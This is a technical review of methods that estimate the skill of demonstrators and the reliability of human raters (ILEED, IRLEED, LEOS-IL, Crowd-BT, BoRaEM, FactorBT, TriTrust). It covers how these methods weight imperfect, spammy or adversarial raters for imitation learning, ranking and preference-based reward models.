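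Now suppose the learned policy is too hesitant in the first two states, and everyone's estimated expertise there is doubled to compensate, to 0.8 and 0.4. By the same rule, estimated expertise in the third state becomes 0.94 and 0.31, about three times the correct value for one person and five times for the other. No single policy in the third state can make up for both errors, because a change in the policy can only offset an error that is the same factor for everyone. Other factors in the first two states might still work for two people, but each additional demonstrator adds a condition without adding a factor to adjust. The proof requires that any set of factors satisfying all the conditions leaves expertise in the third state unchanged.

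The proof also assumes that every demonstrator sometimes visits every state and that the correct state vectors are given, whereas ILEED has to learn them. If each demonstrator has a single expertise for all states, the proof doesn't apply, because all the state vectors are the same and multiplying every expertise by a common factor can fit equally well with a different policy. Beliaev and colleagues used this simpler version in three of their four experiments. In the gridworld tests that compared it with behavior cloning, every group of demonstrators included at least one with an expertise of 0.95 or more, so a policy that fit equally well could be at most about 5% more random. With only mediocre demonstrators, the range of policies that fit equally well would be much wider.

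### How well ILEED worked

According to the paper's summary, ILEED outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average and by up to 60%. These settings appear to be 16 gridworld tests and seven with a robot arm. If so, the published tables show 13 wins, eight ties and two losses, which means the 21 must include ties.

The gridworld tests used simulated demonstrators that followed a trained policy some of the time and acted randomly otherwise, exactly as the model assumes. In the obstacle task, with one demonstrator at skill 0.99 and nine at 0.01, behavior cloning scored 0.18 and ILEED 0.91, close to the original policy's 0.95. When all ten were equally skilled at 0.99, cloning still scored only 0.63 and ILEED 0.94, so some of ILEED's advantage must come from something other than telling demonstrators apart. The random-choice term may keep a few odd actions from distorting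 the policy, which was a very small neural network.

Another simulated experiment tested whether it helps to let expertise vary from state to state. The robot had to complete three different tasks in a row. Each of three demonstrators was an expert in one of them and acted well in the other two only a fraction of the time:

| Skill outside own specialty | Best demonstrator | Behavior cloning | ILEED, one expertise each | ILEED, expertise by state |
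|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The full model, which lets expertise vary by state, combined the strengths of narrow specialists and did much better than any of them. It offered no advantage when the demonstrators were three all-round experts. Beliaev and colleagues found that letting expertise vary by state did not improve performance on the other tasks either.

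The robot-arm tests used real people. Robomimic, a public collection of robot demonstrations, includes 300 recordings of six operators who control a simulated arm that has to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. The collection divides the operators into two better, two okay and two worse ones. The table shows how often the learned policy succeeded:

| Operators in the training data | Behavior cloning | ILEED |
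|---|---|---|
| two worse | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| two okay | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| two better | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| worse and okay | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| worse and better | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| okay and better | 74.0% | 77.3% |
| all six | 78.0% | 78.0% |

ILEED's average gain is 4.8 percentage points, with three training runs per setting. The gains are largest, at around seven points, when both operators belong to the same grade, and zero when all six operators are included. If ILEED's advantage came from separating good operators from bad ones, one would expect the opposite. This evidence is not conclusive, because operators of the same grade may still differ and small datasets leave more room for improvement.

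The table also shows that weak demonstrations can be valuable. Cloning the demonstrations of all six operators worked better than applying ILEED to those of only the two best, so discarding the four weaker operators' demonstrations would have produced a worse policy.

In another test with human data, Beliaev and colleagues took chess endgames from about ten million online games and divided the players into five groups by rating. ILEED ranked the groups correctly without seeing the ratings, but its expertise estimates ranged only from 0.921 for the weakest group to 0.933 for the strongest, and the top two groups differed by just 0.0001. Expertise here means agreement with the policy that ILEED learned, and that policy played badly, losing the equivalent of 3.3 pawns per move on average, compared with 4.0 for cloning and 12.3 for random moves.

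### Unsteady hands and wrong goals

ILEED models all poor performance as randomness, but people can also be consistently wrong. For example, an operator who thinks speed matters more than avoiding spills will pour too fast every time. The moderator who flagged too many comments made the same kind of consistent error.

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, model both kinds of error. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behavior makes sense, and then trains a policy to maximize that reward. In their method, IRLEED, demonstrator i pursues a personal reward r + ε_i, where r is the true reward and ε_i is that person's misunderstanding of it. They choose actions with probability

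$$\pi_i(a\mid s)\;\propto\;e^{\beta_i\,Q_i(s,a)}$$

where Q_i(s, a) is the total reward, by their own standard, that they can expect after taking action a. The number β_i is the person's precision. With only two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with a personal multiplier. If one action is worth 1 more than the other, raising the precision from 1 to 3 raises the chance of picking it from 73% to 95%.

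If the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as how often the robot hits something, then training adjusts the shared weights θ in the direction

$$\sum_i \beta_i\left(\text{features in } i\text{'s data}-\text{features the model predicts for } i\right)$$

More precise demonstrators therefore have more influence on the shared reward. Setting every ε_i to zero and every β_i to 1 gives ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which averages over all demonstrators.

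The extra flexibility makes the ambiguity worse. The personal terms could fit every demonstrator perfectly even with the shared reward at zero. Once they fit, all the differences in the formula above are zero, and the likelihood gives no information about the shared reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani deal with this by penalizing large personal deviations, which makes the shared reward roughly what the demonstrators have in common. This works if their misunderstandings differ, but a misunderstanding they all share becomes part of the estimated reward. The paper gives no guarantee that the method recovers the true reward.

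In simulated gridworlds with five demonstrators, IRLEED improved on ordinary inverse reinforcement learning by 30.3% on average. On a simulated moon landing with imprecise and misguided demonstrators, IRLEED scored 34% above the best demonstrator. ILEED scored 16% below the best demonstrator, and IRLEED's learning algorithm without the demonstrator terms scored 19% below. These are the versions trained only on recorded data. With clean demonstrations, the three methods were within three percentage points of each other.

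The only human data came from two Atari games. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of a trained program with recordings of skilled human players:

| Game and training data | ILEED | Without demonstrator terms | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, program only | 783 | 754 | 768 |
| Space Invaders, program and people | 802 | 755 | 910 |
| Qbert, program only | 5,926 | 8,092 | 8,049 |
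| Qbert, program and people | 5,511 | 8,182 | 9,336 |

IRLEED gained the most from adding the human recordings. However, these were screenshots from web browsers, with different colors and a different frame rate from the program's recordings, and no method learned to play well from them alone. The model also treated all the people as one source. The experiment therefore shows that IRLEED can use mismatched recordings, but it provides little evidence about whether IRLEED can estimate human skill.

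### Guessing who did it

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, take a different approach, called LEOS-IL. They assume that each state-action pair comes either from the best policy or from a single suboptimal policy shared by all demonstrators. A demonstrator's expertise α_i is the share of their pairs that come from the best policy. The suboptimal policy doesn't have to be random, so the model can describe consistent mistakes if all demonstrators make the same ones.

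Under this assumption, a state-action pair can be scored by guessing who produced it. Suppose two demonstrators provide equal amounts of data, one with an expertise of 0.9 and the other 0.1. A pair that surely comes from the best policy has a 90% chance of being the first person's, and one that surely comes from the suboptimal policy has a 10% chance. If a classifier gives a pair a 74% chance of being the first person's, the pair must have an 80% chance of coming from the best policy, because 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

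For more demonstrators, let f(s, a) be the probability that a pair is good and n_i the number of pairs from demonstrator i. If good and bad pairs count as equally common overall, as they do in Pan and colleagues' experiments, then

$$P(i\mid s,a)\;\propto\; n_i\left[\alpha_i\,f(s,a)+(1-\alpha_i)\,(1-f(s,a))\right]$$

The training data records who produced each pair, so a neural network can learn f by predicting the demonstrator. The demonstrators don't have to visit the same states, but they must differ in expertise. Otherwise, a good pair would be equally likely to come from any of them.

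The expertise levels are unknown, so the method starts with random values between 0.1 and 0.9. It trains the scoring network with these values, sets each α_i to the share of that person's pairs that score above 0.5, and repeats. This resembles the fast version of Dawid–Skene, which also gives each item a single label in each round. Sometimes the estimates all end up nearly equal, and the method restarts with new random values.

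The formula also stays the same if every α_i is replaced with 1 − α_i and every f with 1 − f, so the method can separate two kinds of behavior but can't identify the good one. Crowd models usually assume that the majority is right, which would be wrong if most of the data is bad. Pan and colleagues instead have an expert check the predicted labels of five state-action pairs, and they reverse everything if most of those labels are wrong. When they varied the number of checks on a simulated four-legged robot, one check worked about as well as five.

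In a second stage, a new policy is trained in the simulator with −log(1 − f) as its reward. The network keeps training during this stage, using the policy's behavior as examples of bad behavior, because the recorded data doesn't cover everything a new policy might do. It also regularly relabels the demonstrations, treating a fixed top-scoring share as good.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with six demonstrators, each providing 5,000 pairs. They built all the data by mixing pairs from a fully trained policy and a half-trained one. In the wide test, expertise ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and in the low test from 0.05 to 0.15. The table shows the final rewards:

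| Robot | Half-trained policy | Fully trained policy | ILEED, wide | LEOS-IL, wide | ILEED, low | LEOS-IL, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,266 | 6,766 | 1,428 | 6,085 | 1,377 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,030 | 15,948 | 1,526 | 8,751 | 3,768 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 340 | 17 | 305 | 34 | 195 |
| Walker2d | 554 | 5,639 | 440 | 3,959 | 605 | 2,962 |

In the low test, ILEED's rewards were close to those of the half-trained policy. This makes sense because 90% of the data came from that policy, and its mistakes were consistent. A model built on the assumption that mistakes are random will identify consistent behavior as the best policy. In the wide test, LEOS-IL did about as well as a standard imitation method trained on only the good pairs.

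LEOS-IL had one advantage in this comparison, because its policy could train in the simulator while ILEED learned only from recordings. ILEED also got worse late in training. Its best score on the Swimmer in the wide test was 345, higher than LEOS-IL's final 305, but knowing when to stop training to get that score would require the true reward.

The expertise estimates were almost exact in the wide test, with average errors below 0.004. In the low test, the method ranked the demonstrators correctly but overestimated all of them. On the Ant, the estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.25 instead of 0.05 to 0.15. One likely reason is that the method treats good and bad pairs as equally common, when only 10% were good.

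Pan and colleagues also set the share of demonstrations that LEOS-IL relabels as good to the true share, which is information a real project wouldn't have. The true share was 50% in the wide test and 10% in the low test. When they used 20% instead of 10% on the Ant, the reward fell from 5,932 to 1,757. With 5% it was still 5,888, so guessing too low seems much safer than guessing too high.

The more serious doubt is about the assumption of a single suboptimal policy. It held in these experiments because the data came from exactly two policies, but real operators fail in different ways. They also have habits unrelated to skill, and a classifier that guesses who did something will learn those habits too. With the six expertise levels of the wide test, the formula allows at most a 30% chance that a pair came from the best demonstrator. If that person has an unusual grip, the classifier could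 recognize them almost every time, and the formula's closest fit would be to score the grip as perfect. The same grip from the worst demonstrator would count as a mistake, even if it worked just as well.

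## How are raters weighted when they compare two options?

Comparisons are easier to check than demonstrations because two raters can judge the same pair of options. If other raters put passage A above B and B above C, a rater who picks C over A looks doubtful, even if nobody else compared A and C. So, unlike with labels, we can estimate reliability even if each pair goes to only one rater, as long as the raters' pairs have enough items in common.

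The simplest task is to rank a fixed list of items, such as text passages by reading difficulty. The Bradley–Terry model has two problems here. It treats all raters alike, and if a passage wins every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit, so no finite score is best. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) solves the second problem by adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item.

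### Careless raters and undiscerning ones

Chen and colleagues' model, Crowd-BT, is a *flip model*. Rater j makes the Bradley–Terry choice and reports it with probability q_j, and otherwise reports the reverse. If Δ is the score of x minus the score of y, the probability that the rater picks x is

$$P_j(x\succ y)=q_j\,\sigma(\Delta)+(1-q_j)\,\sigma(-\Delta),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

This is the one-coin model, except that the true answer is itself random. It becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model when q is 1. A rater with a q of 0.5 is a spammer, and one with a q of 0 is adversarial.

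Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, start from an idea that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. A rater forms a noisy impression of each item's score and picks the item with the higher impression. Jin and colleagues let the size of the noise differ between raters by dividing it by a personal coefficient γ_j. For one common choice of noise distribution, this gives the *scaled model*:

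$$P_j(x\succ y)=\sigma(\gamma_j\,\Delta)$$

If the noise is normally distributed instead, the cumulative normal curve replaces σ, with γ_jΔ/√2 as its input. The coefficient γ_j is 0 for a spammer and negative for an adversarial rater. IRLEED uses the same formula for demonstrators who choose between two actions.

The two models can look alike on some pairs and very different on others. The table shows how often a rater picks the better item:

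| Score gap | Bradley–Terry | Flip model, q = 0.9 | Scaled model, coefficient 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 59.8% | 56.2% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 88.6% | 88.1% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 90.0% | 99.3% |

The flip model describes inattentive raters. Someone who clicks the wrong button one time in ten does so even on easy pairs, so their accuracy never exceeds 90%. The scaled model describes raters who have trouble telling options apart, so they struggle with close pairs but get the obvious ones right.

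A surprising choice also affects the scores differently in the two models. When one of these raters picks the lower-scored item, the choice pulls the two scores together. We can measure the strength of this pull by differentiating the logarithm of the choice's probability with respect to the gap. In the flip model, the pull is 0.47 at a gap of 0.5, 0.12 at a gap of 4 and almost zero at a gap of 10, because carelessness becomes a better explanation than wrong scores as the gap widens. In the scaled model, the pull grows from 0.28 to 0.44 and 0.50 at the same gaps. A few careless clicks on easy pairs can therefore distort the scores more in the scaled model.

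Jin and colleagues object that Crowd-BT doesn't fit Thurstone's model, in which all the noise enters while the rater is judging the items. As a result, Crowd-BT doesn't extend easily to raters who rank three or more items at once, while the scaled model does. This is an advantage for such data, but it doesn't show that the scaled model describes pairwise choices better. Thurstone's model doesn't fit raters who click without reading, because they never judge the items.

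Both models have the same sign ambiguity as the label models. The scaled model also leaves the overall scale undetermined, since doubling every score and halving every coefficient changes no probability, so its coefficients are meaningful only relative to one another. Both models also work when a neural reward model computes the scores. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) uses the scaled model this way.

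### Fitting the scores and the raters

As with Dawid–Skene, knowing the scores would make it easy to estimate the raters, and the reverse. Chen and colleagues alternate between the two. They suggest starting with a q of 1 for everyone, so that the first round is ordinary Bradley–Terry, and measuring raters on a few gold items only if spammers and adversarial raters might be in the majority. (Later authors have written that Crowd-BT requires gold items, which isn't correct.)

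Chen and colleagues also use the model to choose which comparison to request next. Their algorithm balances testing raters on pairs whose order is already clear with improving the ranking by comparing pairs whose order is unclear. They report reaching 90% of the best accuracy for 3% of the labeling cost.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal et al., 2026) fits the scaled model with an EM algorithm called BoRaEM. For comparison i, let d_i be the score of the item the rater chose minus the score of the other item, and let η_i = γ_j d_i. The log-likelihood is the sum of log σ(η_i) over all comparisons, and there is no simple formula for its maximum. The algorithm therefore gives each comparison an unobserved random number called a *Pólya–Gamma variable*, which doesn't represent anything about the rater or the items. If we knew its value, that comparison's term in the log-likelihood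 would be a quadratic function of η_i.

The E-step replaces each of these numbers with its average under the current estimates:

$$\kappa_i=\frac{\tanh(\eta_i/2)}{2\,\eta_i}\qquad\left(\tfrac14\text{ if }\eta_i=0\right)$$

The M-step then looks for the scores and coefficients that minimize

$$\sum_i \kappa_i\left(\gamma_j d_i-\frac{1}{2\kappa_i}\right)^2$$

where j is the rater who made comparison i. This is a weighted least-squares problem with a target of 1/(2κ_i) for each comparison. If the current estimates make a choice a toss-up, its target is 2 and its weight 0.25. If they favor the choice by 4, the target is 4.15 and the weight 0.12. Every comparison asks for a larger lead than the chosen item currently has, and the estimates settle where opposing comparisons balance.

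The M-step still involves a product of two unknowns, so the algorithm alternates again inside it. With the scores fixed, each rater's coefficient is

$$\gamma_j=\frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i\kappa_i d_i^2}$$

where the sums run over that rater's comparisons. Suppose a rater has judged five pairs, each with a score gap of 1, and picked the better item in four. The sum of the d_i is 4 − 1 = 3. Starting from a coefficient of 0.8, one update gives 1.26. Repeating both steps with the scores fixed gives 1.36, then 1.38, and finally 1.39. This is log 4, the logarithm of the odds of being right 80% of the time, so the coefficient equals the voting weight from the first section. It would differ if the gaps did.

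Shejole and colleagues add a prior that pulls coefficients toward zero. With their default setting, the same rater's coefficient is 0.68 instead of 1.39. If the rater had chosen correctly in 40 of 50 comparisons, it would be 1.24. The model thus treats someone with few comparisons as partly a spammer until there is more evidence.

With the coefficients fixed, the update for an item's score is a weighted average over its comparisons. Each one proposes a value based on the opponent's current score:

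$$\text{proposed score}=r_{\text{opponent}}\pm\frac{1}{2\gamma_j\kappa_i},\qquad \text{weight}=\gamma_j^2\,\kappa_i$$

The sign is plus for a win and minus for a loss. In a toss-up, κ_i is 0.25. If a rater with a coefficient of 1 reports a win, the winner's proposed score is 2 points above the opponent's, with a weight of 0.25. If the rater's coefficient is 0.5, the proposed score is 4 points above, with a quarter of that weight. If the coefficient is −1, the proposed score is 2 points *below* the opponent's, and the weight is again 0.25. The items' scores depend on one another, so the algorithm solves these equations as a linear system. It then centers the scores and fixes their scale.

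### What the convergence theorem covers

As with any EM algorithm, the likelihood never falls from one round to the next. The M-step multiplies scores by coefficients, so it could have poor solutions that no small change improves. Shejole and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, every such solution lies within a certain distance of the best one for that round. This distance is zero if some set of scores and coefficients can match all the round's targets exactly. Otherwise, it depends on the size of the mismatch.

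That result applies to a single round. Over many rounds, the proof shows only that EM approaches a point where the likelihood is flat, which may not be the maximum. It doesn't show that the estimates approach the true scores.

The theorem's conditions are also far from practice. The theorem assumes that all scores lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so two items can differ by at most 0.2. At that gap, a rater with a coefficient of 1 picks the better item only 55% of the time. The software instead rescales the scores to a typical size of 1. The proof also requires the number of comparisons to exceed a constant times the number of raters times the number of items. In the largest dataset that Shejole and colleagues used, the number of raters times the number of items is about 37 million, but there are only 250,249 comparisons.

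The theorem also requires that no rater's comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. This seems to conflict with the previous condition. A rater can compare at most K − 1 different pairs among K items without forming a loop, so M raters can cover fewer than MK pairs. But the constants in the proof require far more than MK comparisons. The theorem may help explain why the alternating updates tend to work, but it doesn't guarantee that they will work on real data.

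Jin and colleagues also fit the scaled model, alternating small updates to the scores and the coefficients. They prove that if the method starts near the true values, it quickly gets closer to them, and the remaining error shrinks as comparisons accumulate. This guarantee is closer to what a user would want, but they leave open how to find such a starting point. In their experiments, they start every rater at a coefficient of 1.

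### How much the weights help

Shejole and colleagues compared these methods on two datasets with known answers. In the first, 4,091 raters looked at pairs of faces from a set of 9,150 and picked the older person. In the second, 624 raters made 11,763 comparisons of the reading difficulty of 472 passages. Accuracy here is the share of all item pairs that the final ranking puts in the right order:

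| Method | Face ages | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, equal raters | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT (flip model) | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Jin and colleagues' method (scaled model) | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM (scaled model) | 79.21% | 69.59% |

Weighting the raters adds at most 0.2 percentage points on the faces and up to two points on the passages, where the flip model does best. BoRaEM and Jin and colleagues' method fit the same model with nearly the same result, so BoRaEM's main advantage is speed. On the faces, BoRaEM took about 7 seconds, compared with 83 seconds for the other method.

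The gain on the faces is tiny partly because the dataset's creators had already removed the worst raters. They used gold items, pairs of faces with a large age gap, and dropped raters who did badly on them. Easy gold items catch careless raters well. At a gap of 10, a rater with a q of 0.6 fails 40% of the time, while a rater with a coefficient of 0.5 in the scaled model fails less than 1% of the time. Raters who were poor at judging age would therefore mostly have stayed in.

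Moderate differences among the remaining raters don't matter much. For close pairs in the scaled model, equal weights are about as good as the best weights would be with only a fraction of the comparisons. If everyone makes equally many comparisons, that fraction is

$$\frac{(\text{average of }\gamma)^2}{\text{average of }\gamma^2}$$

Three example crowds show how much this varies:

| Crowd | Comparisons wasted by equal weights |
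|---|---|
| half the raters at 0.8, half at 1.2 | 4% |
| 100 raters at 1, 80 spammers at 0 | 44% |
| 100 raters at 1, 80 adversarial raters at −1 | 99% |

Each face appeared in about 55 comparisons on average, so wasting 4% of them loses about two per face. Much of the remaining error probably comes from people who look younger or older than they are. Raters tend to misjudge such faces in the same direction, and reweighting the raters can't correct that.

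The gains become large when the crowd gets worse. Shejole and colleagues added artificial raters to the face data until they made up 44% of the crowd. Some chose at random, some always picked the same side of the screen, and some reversed the right answer. As their number grew, plain Bradley–Terry became substantially less accurate. The methods based on the scaled model held up best, followed by Crowd-BT. This shows that the models can handle the kinds of bad raters the experimenters invented, though real ones may be harder to recognize.

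Estimating raters also has a cost. In Shejole and colleagues' simulations without adversarial raters, plain Bradley–Terry did better than the rater models when data was scarce, at as few as four comparisons per rater. Jin and colleagues' simulations allow a comparison of this cost with the benefit. They had nine raters compare 20 items, with about 76 comparisons per rater in the sparsest setting. They measured results by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half the pairs and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

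| Size of coefficient, three raters / six raters | Adversarial raters | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT | Scaled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 / 2.5 | none | 0.820 | 0.803 | 0.807 |
| 10 / 0.25 | none | 0.712 | 0.884 | 0.882 |
| 2.5 / 2.5 | a third | 0.498 | 0.803 | 0.807 |
| 5 / 0.25 | a third | 0.305 | 0.712 | 0.709 |

Modeling the raters lowers tau by less than 0.02 when they are all equally good, and raises it by 0.3 or more when a third of them are adversarial. The choice of rater model seems to matter little, since Crowd-BT did about as well as the scaled model even on data that Jin and colleagues generated from the scaled model.

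The average in the last row hides a serious failure. In this setting, the scaled model reached 0.805 without adversarial raters. With them, it averaged 0.709 over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.38. That average and spread are what one would expect if about 94 runs gave a good ranking and six gave a good ranking in reverse order. With few comparisons and only two really informative raters opposing one informative adversary, the method can end up trusting the adversary.

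Jin and colleagues also paid 199 raters on Mechanical Turk to compare the populations of 15 countries. Bradley–Terry put 92 of the 105 possible pairs in the right order, Crowd-BT 93 and the scaled model 94. These are each method's best results across several settings, and choosing the best setting requires knowing the correct answers. A difference of one or two pairs is too small to favor either form.

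### Raters who favor one side

Some raters tend to pick the option on the left, or the one with the nicer layout, rather than answering randomly or adversarially. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, point out that Crowd-BT treats such raters as random. Someone who always picks the left option gets a q near 0.5, which is appropriate because their choices contain no information. But someone who does this only half the time still gives useful answers.

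Their model, FactorBT, assumes that a rater judges the items on their merits with probability g_j and otherwise responds to irrelevant features of the task:

$$P_j(x\succ y)=g_j\,\sigma(\Delta)+(1-g_j)\,\sigma(b_j\cdot f)$$

The vector f describes the pair's irrelevant features. For example, one entry might be 1 if x is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The vector b_j contains the rater's sensitivity to each feature. This resembles MACE's distinction between knowing the answer and guessing.

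To see what the model gains, suppose a rater judges on merit half the time and otherwise picks the left option, and one item in a pair scores much higher than the other. If the better item is on the left, the rater always picks it. If it is on the right, they pick it half the time. Averaged over both positions, the rater is correct 75% of the time, so the flip model would treat every choice as three-to-one evidence. But a choice of the right-hand item is nearly conclusive, because this rater almost never picks it unless it is better, while a choice of the left-hand item is only two-to-one evidence. The overzealous moderator's two labels also differed in how strong their evidence was.

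Bugakova and colleagues tested FactorBT on the reading passages, adding artificial raters who always chose the first passage. It was the only method whose accuracy stayed stable as they added more, up to one artificial rater for each real one. It also did best before they added any, which they take as a sign that the real raters favored one side. However, Shejole and colleagues later got 69.47% with FactorBT on these passages, below Crowd-BT's 70.02%, and Jin and colleagues found the scaled model slightly ahead of Crowd-BT. A different method did best in each of the three papers, so the small differences between these methods are weak evidence that any one of them is better.

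Bugakova and colleagues at the search company Yandex also had raters compare pages of search results. One test compared the first page of Google's results with the fifth page of Yandex's, so Google should win. The raters came from Yandex's platform and tended to favor Yandex, whose results some could recognize by the design. When the researchers added raters who always picked the left side, FactorBT and plain Bradley–Terry still favored Google, but the other methods didn't always. In a second test, half of the added raters favored the left side and half favored Yandex. Here Crowd-BT looked more stable than FactorBT, even though it has no term for bias. The researchers say this case needs further study.

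FactorBT can correct only for recorded features. A simpler precaution against position bias is to show each pair equally often in both orders. This keeps the bias from favoring particular items, though choices based on position still add noise.

Raters can also favor certain kinds of items. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) presents BARP, a model for ranking people or items that belong to groups. If h_x is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, rater j picks x with probability

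$$P_j(x\succ y)=\sigma\big(\Delta+\theta_j\,(h_x-h_y)\big)$$

The rater in effect adds a bonus of θ_j to the score of every member of the group. If the bonus is 1, the rater picks a member over an equally good outsider 73% of the time. Against an outsider whose score is 4 points higher, the bonus raises a member's chances only from 2% to 5%. The bonus matters most in close decisions, while the bias in FactorBT can also cause errors in easy ones. Nobody has to specify in advance which group might be disadvantaged, because θ_j can be positive or negative.

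On the faces and passages, BARP was only 0.07 and 0.15 points more accurate than plain Bradley–Terry. Those tasks may have had little group bias to correct. A more basic limit is that the model's probabilities stay the same if we raise the score of every member of a group by 1 and lower every rater's θ_j by 1. We can therefore learn from the comparisons that one rater favors the group more than another does, but to tell whether the whole crowd favors the group or its members really are better, we need an outside assumption, such as that the raters' biases average out to zero.

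## Does rater weighting produce better reward models and policies?

Ranking methods such as Crowd-BT and BoRaEM work on a fixed list of items, but a robot in training keeps producing new behavior. In *preference-based reinforcement learning*, the robot acts on its current policy, raters compare pairs of short recordings of its behavior, and a reward model learns from their choices. The policy then trains on that reward model and produces new recordings, and the cycle repeats.

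Hardly any recording, or *clip*, comes up often enough to have its own score to estimate. Instead, a neural network computes a reward r for each state s and action a, and the score of clip x is the sum over its steps:

$$R(x)=\sum_{(s,a)\in x} r(s,a)$$

The difference between two such scores takes the place of Δ in the flip and scaled models.

The policy also determines which clips the raters see next. Suppose careless choices lead the reward model to overrate crawling. The policy learns to crawl, and in the next round the raters mostly compare one crawl with another, so they get few chances to show that they prefer walking.

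### What connects raters who never judge the same pair

Hosseini and colleagues study this setting with a method called TriTrust-PBRL (TriTrust below). It fits the scaled model, so each rater j has a coefficient γ_j that can be positive, zero or negative. In their experiments, each rater judges a separate set of pairs, so no two raters' choices can be compared on the same pair. The raters are connected only through the network, which is trained to fit all their choices with one reward function.

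For example, suppose the reward is a weight v times the robot's speed. Rater 1 judges pairs of clips whose speeds differ by 1 and picks the faster one 73% of the time, so γ₁v = 1. Rater 2 judges different clips, whose speeds differ by 2, and picks the faster one 12% of the time, so 2γ₂v = −2 and therefore γ₂ = −γ₁. We can infer that the raters are equally consistent but have opposite standards, even though they judged no clips in common.

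But the reward might have a second weight, u, for how upright the robot is. If rater 1's clips differ only in speed, rater 2's differ only in posture, and rater 2 picks the more upright clip 27% of the time, then γ₂u = −1. Rater 2 could be reliable, in which case the robot should crouch, or adversarial, in which case it should stand up straight. More comparisons of the same kind can't distinguish between these two cases.

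A real reward network falls somewhere between these two cases. Fitting one rater's comparisons changes the network's weights, which changes the scores of clips that only other raters have judged. How much we can learn about one rater from another's data therefore depends on the network and on how similar their clips are. Hosseini and colleagues say that this describes how training works and does not prove *identifiability*, which would mean that enough data could determine the reward and the coefficients.

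They do prove identifiability for raters who share pairs. If rater 1 picks x over y 88% of the time and rater 2 picks it 27% of the time, then γ₁Δ = 2 and γ₂Δ = −1. Whatever Δ is, γ₂ must be −γ₁/2. The theorem requires shared pairs of this kind, with unequal scores, to link all raters with nonzero coefficients in an unbroken chain. The comparisons must also link all the clips. Any two solutions that give the same choice probabilities are then related by

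$$R'(x)=a\,R(x)+b,\qquad \gamma'_j=\gamma_j/a$$

where a is any nonzero number and b is any number. The constant b cancels out of every score difference. If we also fix the size of the largest coefficient at 1, then a can only be 1 or −1, and what remains is the sign ambiguity.

The requirement that raters share pairs is stricter than necessary, because shared clips can be enough. Suppose rater 1 compares A with B and B with C, while rater 2 compares A with C. The score gap that rater 2 judges is the sum of the two gaps that rater 1 judges, which fixes the ratio of their coefficients. The raters in Hosseini and colleagues' synthetic tests have no clips in common, so neither shared pairs nor shared clips can fix the ratio there. The theorem also assumes that the choice probabilities are known exactly, but a person who judges a pair once gives only one choice.

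### How the coefficients move

TriTrust adjusts the reward network and the coefficients together, in small steps. For a comparison of x and y, let c be 1 if the rater picked x and 0 otherwise. The step then moves the rater's coefficient in proportion to

$$\big(c-\sigma(\gamma_j\Delta)\big)\,\Delta$$

This is the difference between the rater's choice and the model's prediction, multiplied by the score gap.

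Suppose a rater's coefficient is 0.5 and x scores 2 higher than y. The model predicts that the rater will pick x 73% of the time. If the rater picks it 95% of the time, the average log-likelihood gradient for the coefficient is 2 × (0.95 − 0.73) = +0.44, so the coefficient rises. For a spammer, who picks x half the time, the gradient is −0.46. The spammer's coefficient falls until it reaches zero, where the model also predicts 50% and the gradient is zero. For an adversarial rater who picks x 12% of the time, the gradient is −1.22, and the coefficient keeps falling below zero. Once it is negative, this rater's choice of y counts as evidence for x.

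These are averages for a fixed reward. In training, the reward changes along with the coefficients and each step uses only a small sample of comparisons, so a spammer's coefficient may not settle at zero.

The scale of the coefficients causes trouble too. They start at 0.01, and because a comparison's pull on the reward network is proportional to the rater's coefficient, the network would hardly learn anything at first. Later, a consistent rater's coefficient could grow without limit. TriTrust therefore squeezes each coefficient into the range from −1 to 1 and divides by the largest:

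$$\bar\gamma_j=\frac{\tanh\gamma_j}{\max_m|\tanh\gamma_m|}$$

Raw coefficients of 2, 0.1 and −1.5 become 1, 0.10 and −0.94. At the start, all the raw coefficients are equal, so every rater gets a 1 and the first reward update is an ordinary Bradley–Terry update.

TriTrust also multiplies each rater's part of the reward network's training loss by a weight proportional to |tanh γ_j|. In the example, for equal prediction errors, this cuts the near-spammer's influence on the reward from about 10% of the first rater's to about 1%, while the adversarial rater's is still 88% of the first rater's. The weights aren't used to update the coefficients. If they were, training could lower the total loss by reducing the weight of any rater whose choices the model predicted badly.

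### Which direction the reward takes

Everything so far depends on the learned reward having the right sign. If the network has learned the reverse of the true reward, all the updates to the coefficients change sign, and reliable raters end up with negative coefficients. A ranking of reading passages would then be upside down, which someone would probably notice. A robot would learn to do the opposite of what its designers wanted.

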